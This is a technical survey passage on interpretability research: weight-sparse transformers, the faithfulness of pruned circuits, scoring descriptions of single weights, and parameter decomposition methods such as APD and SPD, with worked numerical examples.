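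Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict both kinds of mistake, then produced them. An unmatched bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets. In tests on nested lists of up to about 70 elements, the channel that holds the average weakened as the list grew, and the full model assigned a lower probability to the right answer.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Gao and colleagues take this to mean that the weakness is not peculiar to sparse models, and it is their best evidence that studying a sparse model can help explain dense ones. But the shared failure does not prove a shared mechanism, because dense models could fail for another reason, such as the rarity of long lists in the training text, and nobody traced the averaging in the dense models' weights.

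The description of the circuit is also somewhat simpler than the model. In a later layer, other attention channels amplify the same average, and an MLP near the end helps to produce the answer. Gao and colleagues removed these parts by hand and rescaled two values to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, so they tested whether the later attention layer added anything new. Most of its contribution to the channel was redundant, but not quite all. Replacing that contribution with a multiple of the earlier layer's, plus a constant, raised the loss on the training text by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set it to zero.

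### How far each circuit stands alone

The third circuit tracks the type of the variable `current`. When the program assigns `set()` to it, one attention head copies the name `current` onto the token `set()`. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find the token with the copied name and reads the type from that token. Gao and colleagues understand this circuit only in outline.

They spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three, which they had chosen because they looked simple. In every case they began with a task and let the program find the relevant nodes. Ideally, an inspector could start from the weights, without guessing in advance what behaviour to look for. To estimate how hard this would be, Gao and colleagues counted all the edges that join a circuit's main components to the rest of the network:

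| Circuit | Components | Edges to the rest of the network | Edges per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a quotation | 4 | 41 | 10 |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283 | 47 |
| Type of a variable | 7 | 100 | 14 |

For quotations, 9 of the 41 edges belong to the circuit, and Gao and colleagues think a person could have found this circuit without the task. They doubt this for the other two circuits. The count of 283 edges excludes another 1,217 edges connected to the parts they removed from the bracket circuit. A small circuit can therefore have many connections to parts of the model that do something else. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim later studied whether such edges can be read one at a time.

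How nodes are frozen also affects which circuits are found. A common alternative, activation patching, replaces a node's value with its value on a paired example that has the opposite answer. In one version of the variable task, both examples in a pair use the same variable name, but the name varies between pairs. Patching would then leave the name unchanged and miss the part of the circuit that copies it. Freezing nodes at their averages removes the name, so the circuit has to include that part. Gao and colleagues found the patching test much easier to satisfy, but the resulting circuits were less convincing.

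The researchers report that their circuits do not fully meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing. Among other things, it requires that a circuit still work when the experimenter replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on random training texts, instead of with its average. In early trials, this requirement alone was much harder to meet. Drori's replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits differ from the model's true computation.

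### Bridges to a dense model

A readable sparse model is of limited use if the model people want to understand is dense. Gao and colleagues therefore trained some sparse models to follow an existing dense one step by step. Before each attention and each MLP block, an encoder converts the dense model's residual channels into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts them back. The encoder keeps only the largest values, so this pair, called a bridge, works like a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's channels.

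Training also runs hybrids of the two models, because the sparse model might still compute the next step differently even if the translation at each point were accurate. In a hybrid, the dense model computes up to some point, a bridge translates, and the sparse model computes the rest, or the other way round. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the hybrid's predictions and those of the dense model. A model with four layers has four attention parts and four MLP parts, which would allow 2⁸ = 256 mixtures of dense and sparse. To save computation, Gao and colleagues trained only on hybrids that switch once.

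They then used the sparse model to edit the dense one. They picked a channel that seemed to represent something relevant to a task, measured how its value differed between two versions of a text, and used the bridge to convert this difference into a change in the dense model's values. For instance, if the channel is +2 in a double-quoted string and −2 in a single-quoted one, the full edit is −4 times the channel's row in the decoder, and a half-strength edit is −2 times that row.

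In the first test, the text contained a double-quoted string, and the edit moved the channel for quote type towards "single". The dense model's probability of a closing single quote rose steeply. In the second test, the text ended in `return True`, which needs a new line, and the edit made it resemble `while True`, which needs a colon. The probability of a colon rose less steeply. Gao and colleagues describe both edits as at least partly successful.

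Both tests used the same dense model, which has only four layers, and the two tasks and two channels were chosen by hand. The tests show that a channel in the sparse model corresponds to something that influences the dense model's answer, but the dense model could respond to the edit without using a similar circuit to get from the opening quote to the closing one. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. Parameter decomposition, which splits a trained dense model's weights into simpler components, also avoids training a separate sparse model for use.

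### Cost, mixed meanings and size

Sparse models of this kind take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. One reason is that Gao and colleagues keep the gradients for all the weights in a model, which may number 1.9 billion even if only 1.9 million are nonzero. The other is that scattered zeros break up the solid blocks of numbers that graphics chips process fastest. Nvidia's H100, for example, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on anything else. Faster programs could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra space for wiring and could never match one designed for dense weights.

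Even in the sparsest models, some nodes have several meanings. In circuits for harder tasks, a concept often spreads over a few nodes that also do other things, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network, or that much wider models might get rid of it.

A node can also carry information in how strongly it responds. The node for nesting depth has different levels outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one, so describing only when it is active would be incomplete. To test how common this is, Gao and colleagues restricted every node in a circuit to one of two values. The circuits could still perform many of the tasks, and wider models could perform more of them. For a given total size, models with more nonzero weights usually did better under this restriction but had larger circuits, so the two measures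 of simplicity favour different levels of sparsity.

The largest open problem is size, because Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect to train the most capable models this way, and in a summary of the work they name a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-3, from 2020, as the main goal. A less demanding option is to train a bridged sparse model only on texts about one important behaviour, such as deception or the refusal of requests. Other researchers can get the model with the bracket and variable circuits from OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

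In a comment on the summary, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect that these circuits would be extremely large even if everything went well, and that people might need automated tools to understand them. They also accept that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

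## Independent tests of weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues themselves trained the sparse models, wrote the pruning program and judged the resulting circuits. In 2026, other researchers tested two parts of their claim. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, published in February, Drori trained new sparse models on English stories and tested whether the pruned circuits work the way the full models do. In July, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied single weights rather than circuits, asking how many have a role that a person can describe.

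### Smaller circuits on English text

Drori's models have two layers and learned from 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of short, simple stories. One model is dense and has 1.4 million weights. In the other three, one weight in 64, 200 or 500 is nonzero, which leaves between 0.5 and 1.3 million. Drori pruned each model on three tasks:

| Task | Example | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
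| Pronoun | when mia was at the park, | she |
| Two names | when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him |
| Question mark | why do you want that key | ? |

On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the third task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

Drori measured circuits in nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues reported a sixteenfold reduction in edges. So on these tasks the sparse models also use fewer nodes, unlike the image classifiers that Zhang pruned after dense training. Drori's comparison is rough because the models have different numbers of nonzero weights, and the dense model has the most.

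The circuits were also readable. In the question-mark circuit, one node is positive on words such as "do" and "can" and negative on pronouns. An attention head averages this node's values, giving more weight to earlier tokens. Suppose the node is +1 on "do" and −1 on "you", and the head weights the first word by 0.6 and the second by 0.4. The average is then 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 for "do you" and −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 for "you do", so the sign shows whether the sentence is a question. Drori suspects that this account is incomplete, because the head's weighting toward early tokens is only approximate.

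### What the pruned circuits got wrong

This explanation describes the pruned model. To test whether pruning can produce circuits for things the full model does not do, Drori changed the pronoun task into a nonsense task. The right next word was "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after a sentence about a boy, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about ten nodes to reach a similar loss.

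Pruning adds nothing to a network, but a program that keeps 30 nodes out of 10,000 chooses among more than 10⁸⁷ subnetworks, and specifying one takes about 291 bits. Specifying 10 nodes out of 10,000 takes about 111 bits. By this measure, the real task is easier to find in the model than the nonsense task, and Drori finds the difference in size somewhat reassuring. Even so, a small circuit with a low loss is weak evidence that the full model contains the mechanism, as Cao and colleagues' results with a random BERT already suggested.

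Circuits for the real tasks also differed from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name, as one would expect when the next word depends on whether the name calls for "he" or "she". The pruned pronoun circuit keeps this head but none of its query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and very weakly to anything else. An explanation based on this circuit would leave out how the full model finds the name.

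Some nodes changed their meaning when the program removed others:

| Node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| An early node, two-name task | negative on female names | positive on male names |
| An attention output, two-name task | on the last token, shows the gender of the first name | on the last token, does not depend on the first name |
| An MLP output, question-mark task | negative on questions, about zero otherwise | on the last token, does not predict whether the sentence is a question |

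This could happen if, for example, a node adds two inputs, one that is −1 on female names and one that is +1 on all names. Its total is 0 on female names and +1 on male names. If pruning sets the second input to zero, the total becomes −1 on female names and 0 on male names, which is the change in the first row of the table. The node still separates the genders by the same amount. The other two rows are more serious, because those nodes have a function in the circuit that they cannot have in the full model.

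The last of Drori's tests used prompts of a kind that the pruning program had not seen. In the two-name task, the pronoun should match the first name. But in all the prompts used for pruning, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender:

| Prompt | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
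|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him |
| when rita was at the house, alex hugged | her | her |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | her |
| when rita was at the house, mia hugged | her | him |

The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it must rely mainly on the first rule. Drori pruned it 100 times, changing only the random starting point of the switches and the order of the prompts. The circuit reached the target loss in 77 of these runs. Many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, which means they used the second rule.

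Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning set would presumably remove this error, but this kind of fix works only when the researcher has thought of the alternative rule. Runs with identical settings also produced circuits that follow opposite rules, so one can conclude little from a single circuit.

### Layer normalisation

Drori traced part of the problem to layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers that rescales a token's channel values to a fixed typical size. Pruning shrinks these values because fewer nodes write to the channels. The last normalisation step, just before the model computes its prediction, then magnifies whatever is left.

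Suppose 20 nodes in the full model each add 0.1 in favour of the right answer, and the typical channel value is 2. Normalisation divides the total of 2.0 by 2, which gives 1.0. A pruned model might keep only two of these nodes, which add 0.2 in total. If the typical channel value has also fallen to 0.2, normalisation again gives 1.0, and two nodes appear to have the same effect as 20. The same magnification may explain how the pronoun circuit works without an attention pattern. With equal attention to seven tokens, the name gets only one seventh of the attention, but a later step can scale the result back up.

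To prevent this, Drori ran the full model on each text, saved the number each normalisation step divided by, and used the same numbers in the pruned model. In the example, the two nodes would then contribute 0.2/2 = 0.1, and the circuit would need most of the other 18 as well. As expected, circuits became much larger at a given loss.

Freezing the scale did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. On the two-name task, it made the circuits of one sparse model generalise better to same-gender prompts, but those of a narrower model generalise worse. The second result surprised Drori, who notes that one model may have received worse pruning settings than the other, because a single search for each model and task had chosen the settings for all 100 runs. Drori still thinks that freezing the scale is right in principle.

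### Whether the pruning method is at fault

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about sparse training itself. The four tests do not imply that the full sparse models are hard to understand. But the main evidence for sparse training was that it leads to smaller circuits, and the same algorithm found those circuits. Drori therefore proposes to find a good measure of faithfulness, change the algorithm to satisfy it, and check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

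It is uncertain how far the criticism applies to the original circuits, because the two studies switched nodes off differently. Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values. Drori set them to zero in all the later tests, having found early on that this usually gave smaller circuits. A commenter on the post was surprised, having generally found the opposite in similar experiments. Drori now thinks that freezing nodes at their averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes instead of ten for the task of choosing between "he" and "she", which would make them harder to read.

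Finding a better measure is not simple. Drori ranked nodes by how much the task loss rose when each was switched off, then checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit did badly. However, the missing nodes were often active on nearly all tokens in no recognisable pattern, and Drori suspects that they only keep the network's values in their normal range, much as a constant would. A circuit diagram could reasonably leave such nodes out.

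Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen similar failures and suggested that when a program switches off many nodes, it can select them so that their effects cancel in just the way needed to produce the right answer. The commenter proposes using an adversary (another optimisation program) to search for the combination of nodes outside the circuit that raises the loss most when switched off, rather than switching off all the outside nodes at once.

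Suppose a network gives the right answer when its score is above zero. The proposed circuit is node A, which adds 1 to the score. Node B adds 3, and node C subtracts 5.

| Nodes left on outside the circuit | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none (the usual test) | 1 | right |
| B | 4 | right |
| C | −4 | wrong |
| B and C (the full network) | −1 | wrong |

The usual test accepts A, although the full network gets the answer wrong. An adversary would expose the failure by leaving C on, and switching off random subsets would expose it about half the time. The adversary can also switch off nothing, which leaves the full network, so a circuit for a task that the full model cannot do, such as the nonsense task, could not pass the adversarial test.

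The adversary must also be limited, because if it could choose a different combination for every text, it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit. The commenter therefore makes it use one combination for a whole batch of texts, and says this also removes the need to freeze the normalisation. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a similar requirement for parameter decomposition, which is that unneeded components must be removable in any combination.

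A third commenter asked whether these results were just the lottery ticket hypothesis. The commenter reasoned that a search through enough random subnetworks will find one that works, and that this doesn't make real mechanisms meaningless. Another pointed out that Frankle and Carbin trained their subnetworks after finding them. The searches that worry Drori involve no training, so they have to find a subnetwork that already does the task.

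### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The failure on same-gender prompts is an example of a wider problem with simplified models. Researchers often replace a model's internal values with a simpler summary, for example by keeping only the main directions in which the values vary. Such a summary can match the original closely on data like the training data but much less well on tests that require applying a rule to new kinds of input. Sometimes the summary fails to generalise when the original does, but it can also generalise better than the original. That second error is easy to overlook because it makes the model look more orderly than it is.

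These errors also occur in models that are not sparse. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits on the inputs where the circuit's output differed most from the full model's. Two of them, one for a name task like Drori's and one for completing a Python function's documentation, failed to behave like the full model.

Testing a circuit on unfamiliar inputs can show that it is wrong but not that it is right, because two different circuits can behave alike even on those inputs, as Lange points out in a comment on replacement models. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) likewise treats matching the model's outputs as necessary but not sufficient for matching its algorithm. It describes completeness as the closest available test of the algorithm, but infeasible to compute. In its strict form, completeness requires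 the circuit and the model to agree whichever subset of the circuit's nodes is removed from both, and a circuit of 30 nodes has over a billion subsets.

In practice, researchers use cheaper scores under the same names. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) measures faithfulness and completeness by the probability of a single word:

F = P(circuit) / P(full model)  and  C = P(full model without the circuit) / P(full model)

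A perfect circuit has F = 1 and C = 0. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98, so a circuit that gives it 0.94 has an F of 0.96. On 14 of 15 other prompts, the search found a circuit with an F of at least 0.95 and at most 50 neurons, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Dividing by the full model's probability rules out nonsense tasks, for which that probability would be close to zero. But F compares only outputs, and each circuit has to work on only one prompt. Drori's circuits for the second rule matched the full model on a whole class of prompts but failed on the next.

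### Comparing the circuits of two models

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained their own weight-sparse transformers, with eight layers and about 416 million parameters. The models predict the next step of short artificial proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Depending on the model, between 25% and 90% of the weights are zero, so even the sparsest is much denser than most models in the earlier studies. Sheng and Fu asked whether a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero use the same circuit.

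Sheng and Fu listed the ten most important attention heads in each model's circuit and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. Eight shared heads would give an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. The average for proofs that both models got right was 0.666, but this was mostly due to how the program broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the program took these in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same ones for both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons. For groups of connections, the overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random selection that took the scores into account.

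This does not show that the two models compute their answers differently, because heads are numbered arbitrarily and head 3 in one model may do what head 90 does in the other. In the pair of examples that Sheng and Fu describe in detail, information takes the same general route through both models but passes through different components. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a circuit found in a sparse model has a counterpart in a dense model that learned the same task separately. Gao and colleagues avoid this assumption with their bridges.

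Sheng and Fu also found some evidence that extracted circuits correspond to real parts of a model. In the 75%-sparse model, they switched off only the nodes that were in the circuit for proofs combining several rules but not in the circuits for the separate rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. Because the rest of the model ran normally, this test is less open to the objection that ablating almost everything can produce any answer. The wide range suggests that on some tasks the model hardly needed the extra nodes.

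### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim switch off one weight at a time instead of choosing a circuit. They look for each weight's effects in text like the model's training data rather than in a task chosen in advance. This method could detect other effects that a weight might have outside a given task, such as when a weight that closes strings in one task does something else elsewhere.

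For each weight, the program finds the places that account for 90% of the total change in the model's predictions. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads up to eight tokens on either side of each place and writes 100 candidate descriptions. Each description is also a short Python function that returns true or false for any token, so a computer can test it. For example, one returns true when the token is `import` or `from`.

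The test compares four versions of the model. Let L₀ be its normal prediction loss and L₋ the loss with the weight at zero everywhere. L_in is the loss when the weight works only where the description is true, and L_out is the loss when it works only where the description is false. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_in − L₀)/(L₋ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_out − L₀)/(L₋ − L₀)

A good description has a recovery near 1, because it includes the places where the weight matters, and an inverse near 0, because it leaves none of them out. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a description needs a score of at least 0.75 to pass. Coverage, the share of all tokens for which the description is true, may not exceed one half.

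Suppose that switching off a weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.34000 to 2.34040. If the weight works only at `import` and `from`, the loss is 2.34004, and if it works everywhere else, the loss is 2.34036. Recovery is 1 − 0.00004/0.00040 = 0.9 and inverse is 1 − 0.00036/0.00040 = 0.1, so the score is 0.9. Other descriptions of the same weight might do as follows:

| Description | Coverage | Recovery | Inverse | Score | Result |
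|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `import` or `from` | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | passes |
| `import` only | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | fails |
| any token | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | fails on coverage |
| a random half of all tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | fails |

The last two rows show why the limit on coverage matters. A random description scores about the same as its coverage, so without the limit, one that is true for 80% of tokens would pass. With a limit of one half, random descriptions cannot score much above 0.5. Recovery and inverse usually add up to about 1. The sum would be exactly 1 if a weight affected only the prediction at the same token, but attention can carry its effect to later tokens.

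In Gao and colleagues' model, the real `import` and `from` weight has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%, and switching it off raises the loss by 0.00042. Another weight in that model, part of the circuit that closes quotations, stops the model from ending a string too early. No description based on the current token alone could capture this, since the same quotation mark can open or close a string, and the best attempt scored −0.98. When the function also took the previous eight tokens as input, the score rose to 0.83.

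Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also examined all four nonzero input weights of the neuron that detects double quotes, only one of which is part of the quotation circuit. Three have descriptions that score 0.99 or more, although one of these three barely affects the loss. The fourth scores 0. So the connections that a circuit diagram leaves out can sometimes be interpreted too.

### Shares of readable weights

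Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the test to random samples of nonzero MLP weights from four models. The two sparse models are Gao and colleagues' Python model (about 99% of weights are zero) and one of Drori's story models (about 98%). The other two are Drori's dense story model and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model trained on a broad collection of text. The table gives the percentage of weights with a description that passed.

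| Model | On the text used to write the description | On one new piece of text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Stories, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Stories, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

For the robust rate, they scored each description on ten further pieces of text. The average had to be at least 0.75 and clearly higher than an uninterpretable weight would score, given how much the results varied. Most of the dense models' apparent successes failed this test. Lasting differences between weights accounted for 85–90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models, but only 47% in Pythia. The rest depended on which piece of text the program happened to use.

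The paper's abstract gives the share of interpretable weights in sparse models as 12–31%, which matches none of the columns. The conference abstract, titled *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the figures for one new piece of text, which are 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The robust rates are the safest to quote because they are the least likely to include descriptions that passed by luck. By that standard, 85–90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models remain unexplained.

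The paper adds that, counting the zeros, the great majority of a sparse model's parameters are explained. This is true but not very informative, because the zeros are explained only in the sense that they do nothing. In a model with a million weights, 99% of them zero, a robust rate of 15% means that 1,500 of the 10,000 nonzero weights have a description, while 8,500 that affect the output do not.

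The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which learned from the same text and have the same general architecture. The Python model's higher rate could come from its greater sparsity or from the regularity of code, where a word like `import` has a single use. Smaller effects are also harder to describe reliably. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that change the loss by at least 0.0001 have a robust description, but the dense models have hardly any weights with effects that large. This could explain part of the gap between the sparse and dense models, though the sparse models also did better when the researchers compared weights with effects of similar size.

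A 2026 Transformer Circuits Thread note suggests another reason the weights of ordinary transformers are hard to read. It found that among the effective weights linking parts of a trained model, helpful and harmful ones occur at every size. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01. Someone who reads the largest connections first would therefore spend time on some that never matter and miss smaller ones that do.

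The exact rates also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Across four such writers, the share of descriptions that passed on a given set of weights varied by up to 30 percentage points, and stronger writers produced more that passed. The four models in the table ranked in the same order whichever language model wrote the descriptions, so the conclusion that sparse weights are easier to describe is much firmer than any particular percentage.

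Drori's criticism of pruned circuits applies much less to this method. A pruning program can choose among a huge number of subnetworks, and the normalisation then hides how much it has removed. Here the program removes one weight and chooses among 100 descriptions, which must then work on new text. One of Drori's own sparse models has more than six times the robust rate of its dense counterpart, which also fits Drori's view that the problem is the pruning and not sparse training.

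### When a weight matters and what it does

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their rates as a lower bound, since some weights may have a clear role that the descriptions cannot express. Most of the accepted descriptions check for one token or its neighbour. None tracks anything across a whole text, and a short Python function cannot test whether a phrase refers to a person. The new pieces of text came from the same source as the old ones, so the method has not yet been tested with anything like Drori's same-gender prompts, and nobody knows whether the descriptions hold for other kinds of text.

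Even a perfect description of when a weight matters would not explain how it works together with other weights. One neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero inputs, of which 66 have effects too small to measure. The researchers sorted the other 20 by their descriptions:

| Inputs | Where they matter | Effect on the neuron |
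|---|---|---|
| 6 | verbs of speech, such as "said" and "shouted" | raise it |
| 3 | words such as "thought" and "believed" | lower it |
| 1 | "would" and "could" | lowers it |
| 7 | commas and full stops between clauses | contribute to its negative values |
| 3 | particular words or phrases, such as "as" | varies |

Someone who looked only at the neuron's activity would call it a speech-verb detector and miss that it also actively rejects verbs of thinking. Some of these descriptions are weak. The one for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27, but the researchers keep it because it fits the rest of the group.

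Switching off one weight at a time also misses weights that can substitute for each other. If two connections carry the same signal and either is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. The circuit that tracks nested brackets shows another limit. One could correctly say that its first weights matter at opening brackets, but that would be true whether the model counts the brackets or averages them. Gao and colleagues had to trace the whole circuit to tell these two possibilities apart.

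## Simplifying a dense model after training

Gao and colleagues' models are readable because they were sparse during training, but the models that people use are dense. Researchers can build bridges between the two, but they can also leave a dense network as it is and look for a simpler way to write down its weights. If the new description adds up to exactly the same weights, the network's predictions do not change, so it loses no accuracy. The open questions are whether the description is simple and whether its parts match anything the network does.

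### Components that add up to the network

All the weights of a network together form one long list of numbers, θ. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write this list as a sum of C other lists of the same length:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

They call these lists parameter components and their method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD assumes that, on any one input, a network uses only part of what it has learned. For instance, a language model might store the fact that the sky is blue in small parts of many weights, spread over several layers. One component could hold all these parts, and removing it should then change the model's output only when the model uses this fact.

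A model's weights can be split into a sum of components in infinitely many ways, so Braun and colleagues set three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights (faithfulness), as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the output on any one input (minimality), and each should be as simple as possible (simplicity). They measure simplicity by rank. A matrix of rank one responds to a single pattern in its input and produces a single pattern in its output, and a matrix of rank two is the sum of two such matrices.

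A sham decomposition can still be faithful and minimal. Suppose someone trains nine new networks, each an expert on one of the original network's nine tasks, and calls them components 1 to 9. Component 10 is θ minus their sum. One expert is then enough for any input, but the experts may work quite differently from the original network. To rule this out, Braun and colleagues require that the unneeded components can be removed wholly or partly, in any combination, without changing the output. The sham fails this test because an expert plus half of component 10 would produce nonsense.

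### Mechanistic description length

Braun and colleagues derive minimality and simplicity from the minimum description length principle. What they describe in bits, however, is the set of components that the network uses on one input. It takes log₂ C bits to identify an active component and α bits per rank to give its strength. The mechanistic description length of an input x is therefore

L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α × rank of the component)

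summed over the components active on x. With 1,024 components and α = 8, an input that uses three components of rank one takes 3 × (10 + 8) = 54 bits. Giving a strength for all 1,024 would take 8,192. The first term favours few active components and the second favours low rank. Faithfulness enters as a separate penalty on the difference between θ and the sum of the components.

The formula also determines when two pieces should count as one component. Two pieces of rank one that are active together take 36 bits if they are separate and 10 + 16 = 26 bits if they are merged. When only one is needed, the merged component still takes 26 bits, but the separate piece takes 18. Merging therefore saves bits on average if both are needed in more than 44% of the cases where either is. The general threshold is α/(α + log₂ C), so α, which the experimenter has to choose, sets how finely the method divides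 the network. A very large α splits everything into pieces of rank one, while α = 0 merges everything back into the original network.

Hinton and van Camp's description length covers all the weights, as does the fraction code for small recurrent networks. The mechanistic description length leaves out the numbers inside the components, so a decomposition can take more space than the network it describes and still give a short description of every input. This measure is useful for explaining one particular answer, but it does not show how long an account of the whole network would be.

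### Five features in two dimensions

Minimising L(x) directly is impractical because ranks and counts change in jumps. APD instead uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output and selects those with the highest estimates. It then trains the selected components to reproduce the original output on their own, while applying a smooth penalty that approximates rank.

Braun and colleagues tested this on small networks for which they had an idea of the right answer. One is a toy model of superposition that squeezes five inputs through two hidden units and tries to reproduce them:

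output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has two rows and five columns, one for each input, and most inputs are zero at any given time. Drawn as arrows in the plane, the trained columns can form a regular pentagon. To see what the components should be, take arrows of length 1, a bias of −0.31 on every output, and a first input of 1 with all the others at zero:

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
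| Before the bias | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Final output, using all of W | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final output, using only the first column of W | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other four columns make no difference on this input. (Longer arrows would bring 0.69 up to 1.) The natural components are therefore five matrices that each contain one column of W and zeros elsewhere. They add up to W, each has rank one, and only one is necessary for an input with one active feature. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into parts of rank one, could not produce these five because it yields at most two parts for a matrix with two rows.

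APD found all five. The average cosine between its columns and the true ones was 0.998, an angle of about 4 degrees, but its columns were only 0.89 times as long. Because the components still added up to W, the missing part must have been in other components, and Braun and colleagues suspect that each one does a small part of the computation that belongs to the others. The result was also brittle, since they had to change how they calculated the attributions and the change did not help in other experiments. A larger version with 40 features in ten dimensions was easier to decompose.

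### Random ablation in place of estimates

Each APD component is as large as the whole network, so 1,000 components take 1,000 times the network's memory. The experimenter must also guess in advance how many components are active on an average input, and a wrong guess ruins the result. Gradients can also be misleading. For example, if an attention head gives 99.9% of its attention to one token, a small change in its scores has almost no effect, but removing the scores would spread its attention across many tokens.

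To avoid these problems, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, divide each weight matrix into "subcomponents" of rank one. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a subcomponent takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. A tiny network for each subcomponent predicts its causal importance g on the current input, from 0 to 1. The program then multiplies the subcomponent by

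m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on, one with g = 0.6 ends up between 60% and 100%, and one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between off and on. Training requires the altered network to reproduce the original output. Setting every g to 1 would achieve this trivially, so a penalty pushes the g's down. A subcomponent can therefore keep a low g only if the network tolerates its partial or complete removal along with random amounts of the others. This is stricter than the usual circuit test, which switches off everything outside the circuit at once and which misleading circuits can pass.

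The stochastic method (SPD) recovered the columns of the toy models almost perfectly:

| Toy model | Method | Average cosine with the true columns | Length relative to the true columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, extra matrix | SPD | 1.000 | 0.992 |
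| 40 features, 10 dimensions, extra matrix | SPD | 1.000 | 1.031 |

In the last two models, an extra matrix passes the hidden values on unchanged. Methods that decompose activations can divide such a layer into ever finer features as they are allowed more features, a problem called feature splitting. SPD found only two subcomponents for the extra matrix in the small model and ten in the large one, in each case the fewest that can add up to the matrix. APD failed on these models.

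In another toy model, 50 neurons learn to compute 100 functions, one for each input. APD and SPD both split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per function. APD also found about 100 parts in the matrix leading out of them, and Braun and colleagues accepted this as correct. SPD instead found 50 subcomponents there that seem to act together as a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues, all three of whom co-wrote the APD paper, now think APD's result came from a wrong guess about the number of active components. SPD's result fits the network better. This shows that a plausible decomposition can be wrong even in a small network, and in a language model nobody has a list of true components to check against.

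### From toy models to language models

Random ablation can also miss harmful combinations. If the output breaks only when ten particular subcomponents are all more than half ablated, random sampling will hit that combination at most once in 1,024 tries. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore search adversarially for the most damaging combination, much as a commenter on Drori's post proposed for circuits. With this method, called VPD, they decomposed a whole language model for the first time. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters.

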